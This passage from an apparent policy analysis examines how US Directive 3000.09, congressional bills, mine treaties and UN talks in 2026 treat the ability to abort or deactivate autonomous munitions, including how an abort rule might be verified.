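| Not in the directive | Nearest requirement | What a buyer could add for the imagined munition |
|---|---|---|
| A reliability figure | "Sufficient confidence" from testing and training | 0.999 at 95% confidence for the stop path, with a separate figure for each phase of flight |
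| A required abort link | Limits on time and area | A link that can carry an abort until 1.1 seconds before impact, and a fallback for jamming |
| A rule on authenticating aborts | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering | A tag, a counter and a separate key for each sender |
| Supervision of every autonomous weapon | Senior approval for most unsupervised weapons | A named operator for each munition, or a written reason for having none |

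There is a decent argument against requiring an abort link in every weapon. Nobody can redirect a Storm Shadow after launch, and many homing missiles have no link at all, so a universal rule would exclude weapons that armies have used for decades. But that doesn't justify omitting a reliability figure for weapons that do have an abort. The same under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of an autonomous weapon that isn't AI. A separate stop path is such a part, so the department could set a reliability figure for it without first solving how to test a neural network.

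Supervision is optional under the directive because operator-supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon. Operators of these weapons must by definition be able to intervene even if the weapon has failed, so a programme that calls its munition operator-supervised should have to show that the abort works after the main computer fails. Other programmes don't have to pass that test, although they will usually need senior approval.

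### Changes between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive had a rule about lost communications that the 2023 version lacks. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform, it had to be designed so that it would not select and attack new targets if communications failed or deteriorated.

The omission may matter less than it seems. Under the 2023 text, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous only if its makers intend it to attack only selected targets. A munition designed to start its own search when jammed therefore has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. The 2012 rule doesn't seem to have been an absolute ban either, because senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it.

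The 2023 text dropped the 2012 rule's test of the design itself. Suppose a munition loses its link in half of its attacks. In a tenth of those attacks, its tracker also loses the truck the operator marked, and 30% of the time it then locks onto another vehicle. About 15 in every 1,000 attacks would therefore be on a vehicle that nobody selected. Because nobody intended this, the munition can keep its semi-autonomous label under the 2023 text. Under the 2012 rule, a reviewer could have rejected the design or sent it to senior officials.

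The other change that affects stopping is that some supervised defensive weapons can now skip senior review even if no one is near them. In 2012, they had to protect a staffed base or be on board a crewed platform. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, notes that this kept someone close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemption also covers networked weapons located away from the base they defend, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. If a gun on an uncrewed boat fails to respond to a stop order, no sailor is there to cut its power, so the operator needs a second receiver on board that can do so.

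Several smaller changes in wording also affect an abort, and not all of them loosen the rules:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to its limits | End the engagement or seek operator input | End the engagement or obtain operator input |
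| New operating states after the first operational tests | Each one gets tested | Each one gets tested as the Pentagon's test office directs |
| Which acquisition routes the testing rules cover | Not stated | All of them |

Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic for a learned policy. The change on operating states may matter more in practice because it relies on the test office that lost much of its staff in 2025.

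### How the Pentagon and its critics read it

When the Pentagon released the directive's 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, who ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change". According to Breaking Defense, he also said that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon. Garamone (2023), writing for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the duty to use these weapons with care and within the law of war still applied.

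Outside experts who spoke to Breaking Defense largely agreed that the directive sets no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and they welcomed its flow chart and new working group. There is disagreement about whether the directive is enough. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to write safeguards into the 2027 defence bill.

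Flexible wording suits a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, which need different aborts, but it gives reviewers little basis for rejecting a weak abort. Outsiders can't tell how often this problem arises, because the Pentagon won't discuss the review of any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it has approved and refused without revealing details, such as a munition's timers, that would help an enemy jam it.

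### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers advises the approvers.

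Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

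An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing. The department's acquisition rules must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, so that an investigator can later check the reasons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive required three senior officials to request the waiver jointly and did not allow it to cover the legal review. Under the 2023 version, any one of four officials can request it, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate clause still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews. Scharre describes the waiver as effectively an escape clause from the approval process.

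The waiver doesn't apply to the rules on limits, deactivation or testing, so a munition fielded under it should still have a working abort. But the waiver removes the requirement for senior officials to check that abort. The directive also doesn't define "urgent" or set an expiration date for waivers.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. It doesn't give Congress a veto, and a force that launches 1,000 munitions a month could launch that many before the committees are notified.

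### A learned munition in the flow chart

Whether the imagined munition needs senior review depends less on its neural network than on who selects the target. The same airframe, camera and model can produce four different cases:

| How the munition works | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| The operator approves each truck, and the software follows it | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The operator allows attacks on any military truck in an area for ten minutes | Yes, because a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group" |
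| The operator approves each truck, but the munition searches for others if it loses the link | Yes, because it has an autonomous mode |
| The munition could search by itself, but its orders forbid crews to use that mode | Unclear |

The last case is difficult. According to Just Security, the military fields some weapons that could run fully autonomously as semi-autonomous ones, relying on doctrine and policy alone. The flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, but intended use can change more quickly than hardware. A reviewer should ask whether engineers removed the search mode or only hid it. If a crew can turn it on from a menu, it is sensible to review the munition as an autonomous weapon.

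Suppose the army chooses the version that searches for any military truck. This version has no earlier approval, is not semi-autonomous, does not defend a crewed platform or an uncrewed vehicle, and has a lethal warhead. The answer to each question in the flow chart is therefore no, so it goes to senior review.

The officials have seven things to verify before development and seven more before fielding. These bear most directly on stopping:

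| What the officials verify | Stage | What the programme could show them |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon keeps to its limits, or else stops or asks | Development | A clock and boundary check outside the model, and a block on late dives |
| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Development | How often the network mistakes buses for trucks in the region where it will fly |
| Operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions | Fielding | Timed aborts by ordinary crews in every phase of flight |
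| Monitoring can detect changes in surroundings, data and use | Fielding | A log of every abort order and its result |
| Engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly | Fielding | A retrained model that has passed the abort tests again |

A programme could pass all five with a poor abort function if nobody asks how often it fails. The officials should therefore refuse approval until they have seen the rates of missed and false terminations, including those for the dive.

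A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. Moving a munition from desert to a town should count, because its error rate may jump. Monthly retraining is harder to judge. If each update increases the share of buses its network mislabels by 10% relative to the previous version, a 1% error rate becomes 3.1% after a year. No single update looks substantial, so reviewers should compare each version with the one officials approved, not with last month's.

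These officials never review the version in which an operator approves each truck. This gives builders a good reason to keep a person choosing targets, but it also means no senior official has to examine the abort. The military service buying the munition should apply the same checks itself.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No updated directive was public by 5 December. The Pentagon may have issued one internally, but programmes outside any classified process still have to work from the 2023 version.

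The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers, which could mean fewer or quicker reviews. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no time limit for that action, so an operator who watches a munition hit a bus and then corrects the next one has arguably met it. An update that only copies the definition would therefore add little to an abort requirement.

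The memorandum is firmer about suppliers, requiring the government to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier with its own abort key would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places the contract rules in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It also notes that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators.

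NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive is now central to a wider argument about military AI and that it lacks specific testing protocols. The criticism is fair about the lack of detail, but the 2023 text does require developmental and operational tests of AI in weapons. An update could close the most obvious gaps by restoring the 2012 rule on lost links and setting a reliability figure for the stop path.

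It should also account for a new buyer, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September and which will have powers similar to those of a military service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. The new command would have to follow the directive, but it isn't on that list.

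### Bills in Congress

A law could require an abort capability in terms that the Pentagon couldn't change on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed such a law in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's bill would require autonomous weapons to allow operator supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and record how they selected targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the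 bill would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous systems without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09 and has never had a clear definition.

The committee drew heavily on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also on one that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), requires mechanisms to intervene in or terminate the use of force, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company that designs a munition without a radio could argue that an abort mechanism isn't appropriate to its design. A stronger version would require the company to justify leaving out the radio.

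Kelly's bill also requires fail-safes that enable manual control when an enemy jams or spoofs the weapon. Operators cannot manually control a munition that depends on radio while its link is jammed, so requiring a built-in lost-link fallback would be more useful.

Other parts of the bill would help more. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that can attack without supervision, its test office would have to certify that the weapon is reliable and keeps people responsible for the use of force. The tests would include jamming and attempts to manipulate the weapon, and testers would have to repeat them after any significant software update. Within 18 months, the office would publish standards with reliability benchmarks, which might finally include a figure. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress would also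 have to fund the work.

The bill's incident database would also record cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if it did not attack, so it would include wrong attacks that an operator aborted in time. Together with the records of missed terminations, these cases would give the Pentagon its first broad measure of how well aborts work in service.

The House version would instead make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force, including planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could cover the planner that Directive 3000.09 may miss, but guidelines are easier to change than a law. In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was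 still considering safeguards while Hegseth pressed ahead with drones and AI.

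## Meeting international law and proposed rules on deactivation

The directive and the bills in Congress apply only to the United States, while a treaty can bind many countries. Since 1907, some treaties have required weapons to become harmless.

### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War kept sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended in 1905. Under the eighth Hague Convention, adopted in 1907, navies may lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

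The convention specifies the result and lets each navy choose the mechanism. For example, a switch that opens when the mooring cable goes slack would satisfy the rule on anchored mines.

A one-hour limit suits a drifting mine, which covers 3.6 km in that time at 1 metre a second. The munition imagined earlier would cover 144 km in an hour at its cruising speed of 40 metres a second. To stay within 3.6 km, it would have to become harmless within 90 seconds of losing its link.

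Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and with both mechanisms together, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

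The protocol describes self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. A battery is a good backup because it runs flat even if the self-destruct timer has failed. If a tenth of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup only has to work in 99% of those to meet the one-in-1,000 limit.

These rules show that governments can agree on how often a weapon may fail to stop, but they don't specify how to prove that a weapon meets the limit. The protocol's technical annex gives no confidence level. At 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs 29 trials without a failure to demonstrate the 10% limit and 2,995 to demonstrate the one-in-1,000 limit.

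Both treaties also made allowances for old weapons. The Hague Convention required navies without suitable mines to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the 1996 protocol let countries defer compliance for up to nine years for mines already made. An abort rule would probably contain a similar allowance, which would cover the munitions least likely to have a working abort.

A mine's timer is also easier to make reliable than an abort link, because an enemy can't jam the timer from a distance. A treaty could set a maximum failure rate for an abort receiver under stated test conditions, but not for the whole link in combat.

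The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off without any further human decision. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recounts that an overwhelming majority of states judged the limits insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned the mines altogether in 1997. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions instead used self-destruction and self-deactivation to help define which weapons remain legal.

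### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions covers attacks rather than particular weapons. It requires attackers to call off or pause an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The United States, India and Israel have not joined this protocol. The ICRC considers the duty part of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the customary version, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

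International law has a clear rule for an operator who sees a bus beside the target and can still abort the attack. Governments disagree about whether the rule also requires weapons to let an operator abort.

On the narrow reading, the duty covers only what people can see and do. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells every day, although nobody can call a shell back. A commander who checked the target properly before firing has therefore complied, even if a bus arrives while the shell is in the air.

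The ICRC goes further and argues that the duty to cancel continues during an attack, so instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own. An automatic safety feature, such as a self-deactivating fuze, doesn't fulfil the duty on its own either. Using an autonomous weapon also doesn't excuse an army from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law "may require" the army to choose it.

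In September 2026, governments debated a proposal that would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The debate took place at the last session of the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Singapore objected that the proposal implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully.

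Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Canada held that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Even the ICRC's delegate agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but in the ICRC's view people must control its effects.

Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring a live abort in every weapon, but it doesn't justify going without one when an army has a choice. On the narrow reading, an army could avoid the duty by buying munitions without a camera link, since nothing would then "become apparent" to anyone. The duty to choose weapons carefully prevents this. Suppose an army has two versions of the imagined munition, one with an abort link and one without. Near a town, it should use the version with the link unless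 it has a strong reason not to. Against a warship in heavy jamming and far from other vessels, the link may make so little difference that either version is lawful.

The same reasoning applies to staffing. An operator who sees a bus three seconds before impact does not break the law by failing to stop the munition. But in the earlier example, giving one operator 20 munitions raised the average abort time from 6.5 to 24.6 seconds. A commander who assigns that many munitions to one operator near a town has made many aborts infeasible before the attack begins, and should have to justify the assignment as a choice of method.

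A live abort is also close to current practice. According to the ICRC, human operators already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, although many of these weapons are defensive systems fixed in place.

### What the current texts require

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revised after each round of talks. *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, contains a clause on deactivation. The table compares this text with the ICRC's treaty proposal and three sets of principles that governments have adopted.

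Three policies on military AI are relevant to deactivation: the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), NATO's principles of responsible use (2021), and British policy, which the defence ministry puts into practice through JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI.

| Text | Status | Wording that bears on stopping |
|---|---|---|
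| GGE on LAWS | Draft, since replaced | Weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves |
| ICRC | Proposal for a treaty | "in a timely manner, to intervene and, where appropriate, deactivate operation of the AWS" |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" |
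| NATO principles | Alliance policy | "disengagement or deactivation of systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" |
| UK policy | National policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets |

Because the rolling text says "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio would satisfy the clause, although nobody could stop its attack. The ICRC's position is that people must be able to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and that a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism may replace an abort only where intervention isn't feasible.

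Neither text defines "timely". For the imagined munition, a timely deactivation would have to come before the last 1.1 seconds of the dive, but an army could argue that switching off its search within an hour is also timely.

The American and NATO wording closely resembles the "governable" principle in Directive 3000.09 and shares its weakness of covering only systems that misbehave.

JSP 936 focuses on who must assess and accept the risks of an AI system over its life. This is useful for an abort function because somebody has to review the evidence that it is reliable, but each project still has to choose its own reliability figures.

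None of the texts in the table has a number comparable to those in the mine protocol. The ICRC says a weapon without a live abort should have a backup that stops it from functioning once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". This wording closely follows the 1996 protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which, unlike the stricter rule on anti-personnel mines, sets no failure rate.

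The texts also treat self-destruction and self-neutralization as interchangeable. They nearly are over open sea, but over a town self-destruction drops fragments on people, while self-neutralization drops a disarmed airframe. The Hague Convention's requirement that the weapon "become harmless" is better because it specifies the outcome that matters to the people below.

### The expert group's final report

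The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so the December draft is no longer the latest text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Anyone writing a specification should take the exact wording on deactivation from the report, because delegations were still changing the surrounding paragraphs in the final week.

Participants disagreed about how strongly to word the practical measures. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC says that the measures are a minimum and that governments must not present them as optional. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada, however, didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

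They also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control or create a new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. An army could therefore accept the report and still build a munition that nobody can abort.

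The chair recorded that the report's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the weapon's purpose. A munition that could search for targets by itself would therefore fall under the definition even if orders forbid crews to use that mode. It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09, which relies on intended use, covers that case.

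The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" keeps a weapon outside the definition only if the people planning the attack chose the group themselves, for example a particular formation of vehicles. If they name only a class, such as military trucks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack, the definition covers it.

The draft the chair circulated in July did not include two limits that the ICRC wanted. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for a rule restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank doesn't change status like the civilian bus in the ICRC's example, which carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike.

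The second limit would reduce the need for aborts. The imagined munition targets trucks, and the ICRC warns in its position paper that a weapon searching for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If the munition could attack only tanks, fewer civilian vehicles would resemble its targets. But commanders would lose a large share of the targets they care about, since armies move most of their supplies by truck.

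The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and names machine learning as a likely cause. A frozen network avoids one of its concerns, that a weapon's functioning may change after activation, but may still be too opaque to pass the ICRC's broader test. The December draft had a narrower rule on such changes. It said a system may not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.

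### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began meeting in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a decision.

The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, as the conference president, Julien Thoeni, put it in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. The parties settled on the word "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate". Thoeni expects the work to establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with restrictions.

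States left open whether the UN talks will produce a legally binding result. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that negotiators spent hours on a few words and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

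The outcome of the talks does not change the legal duties for a munition in development now. Article 57 and the mine rules still apply to the countries that accepted them. But a programme that takes five years will field its weapon after the talks are due to end, so it makes sense to leave room in the design for a separate abort receiver and a fuze that can disarm in flight.

### What the governments and campaigners want

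At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for preventive restrictions. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each country to decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, an army could count the instructions it gives a weapon before launch as human control, and have no way to abort the attack.

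The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, Chronicle.lu reports. Washington has long argued that countries should apply existing law better instead of writing a new treaty, and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the technology's humanitarian benefits. It therefore has few objections to deactivation as a design feature and mainly opposes a treaty that would require it.

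China welcomed the expert group's report and called for a new mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, it used five features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. One of the five is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. This makes the ability to abort central to the law, but it also leaves a loophole. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an abort that works one time in ten might be enough to make it acceptable.

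India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, arguing that the Convention was the right forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against military necessity. India has also called a binding treaty premature.

A treaty has gained supporters. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 parties (including France, Germany and Pakistan) and three observer states. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

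Austria told the United Nations meeting in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria also complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the report and had important paragraphs deleted. Panama argued in the expert group that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an attack by an autonomous weapon is a war crime.

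Campaigners wanted binding rules sooner. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and Human Rights Watch warned that the technology is advancing faster than the talks. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to a procedural option for states if they could not agree on a mandate by consensus.

Some observers and former military officials now want countries to consider negotiating outside the Convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was negotiated that way, so no single government could block it. But the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of that treaty. If the same happened with a treaty on autonomous weapons, the strictest abort rules might apply to the armies least likely to launch thousands of autonomous munitions.

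Governments seem closer to agreeing on deactivation than on a whole treaty. The Political Declaration and China's paper both treat being able to stop a weapon as desirable, and Russia accepts that human control is important. A general clause on deactivation may therefore survive until 2028. Agreeing on a figure would be harder, because armies that expect jamming want their munitions to stay armed for a while after losing their communications link.

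### Could outsiders verify an abort rule?

Other countries can roughly check compliance with the mine rules by counting the mines that remain. If far more than a tenth of the scattered mines are still intact after 30 days, the user has broken the rule or bought defective mines. A failed abort leaves much weaker evidence, because someone examining a burnt bus can't tell whether the operator sent an abort order.

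The expert group's December draft had no inspection system. It encouraged countries to voluntarily exchange their legal review practices, and required each one to investigate possible violations by its own forces. In September, Türkiye told the United Nations meeting that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

Source code and training data would be of limited use to inspectors. Even with a network's weights, they couldn't work out how it would behave in every situation, and the owner could load another version after they left.

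A separate stop path would be much easier to inspect. Inspectors could pick receivers at random from a stockpile, send each an abort order on a test bench and measure whether the relay opens and the fuze becomes safe. If 50 of 1,000 munitions had no working abort, testing about 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the faulty ones. The owner could supply temporary keys for the test so that the inspectors wouldn't learn the real ones.

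That wouldn't catch a receiver that responds to the test key but not the operational one. But armies usually want to be able to stop their own weapons, so they have little reason to disable the abort order. They have more reason to lengthen the loss-of-link timer, because the timer cancels attacks when the link is jammed. In most designs the timer is a software setting that a crew can change in seconds after the inspectors leave.

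A physical timer would be harder to change. For example, the fuze could draw power from a capacitor that the receiver recharges whenever a valid message arrives. Without messages, the charge would run out after about two minutes and the warhead could no longer go off, much as a scattered mine stops working when its battery runs out. Inspectors could open a few fuzes and measure how long the charge lasts. An army could still replace the capacitors later, but it would have to replace them in every munition, and another inspection might find the new ones.

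This openness would put the army at a disadvantage, because an enemy who learns that the charge lasts two minutes also learns how long to jam the munition to make it a dud. A treaty could partly avoid this by setting only a maximum, such as five minutes, and having neutral inspectors confirm that each type stays below it without publishing the actual time. Countries would then have to trust the inspectors with information an enemy could use to defeat their weapons. The governments that refused even the word "negotiate" are unlikely to accept this soon.
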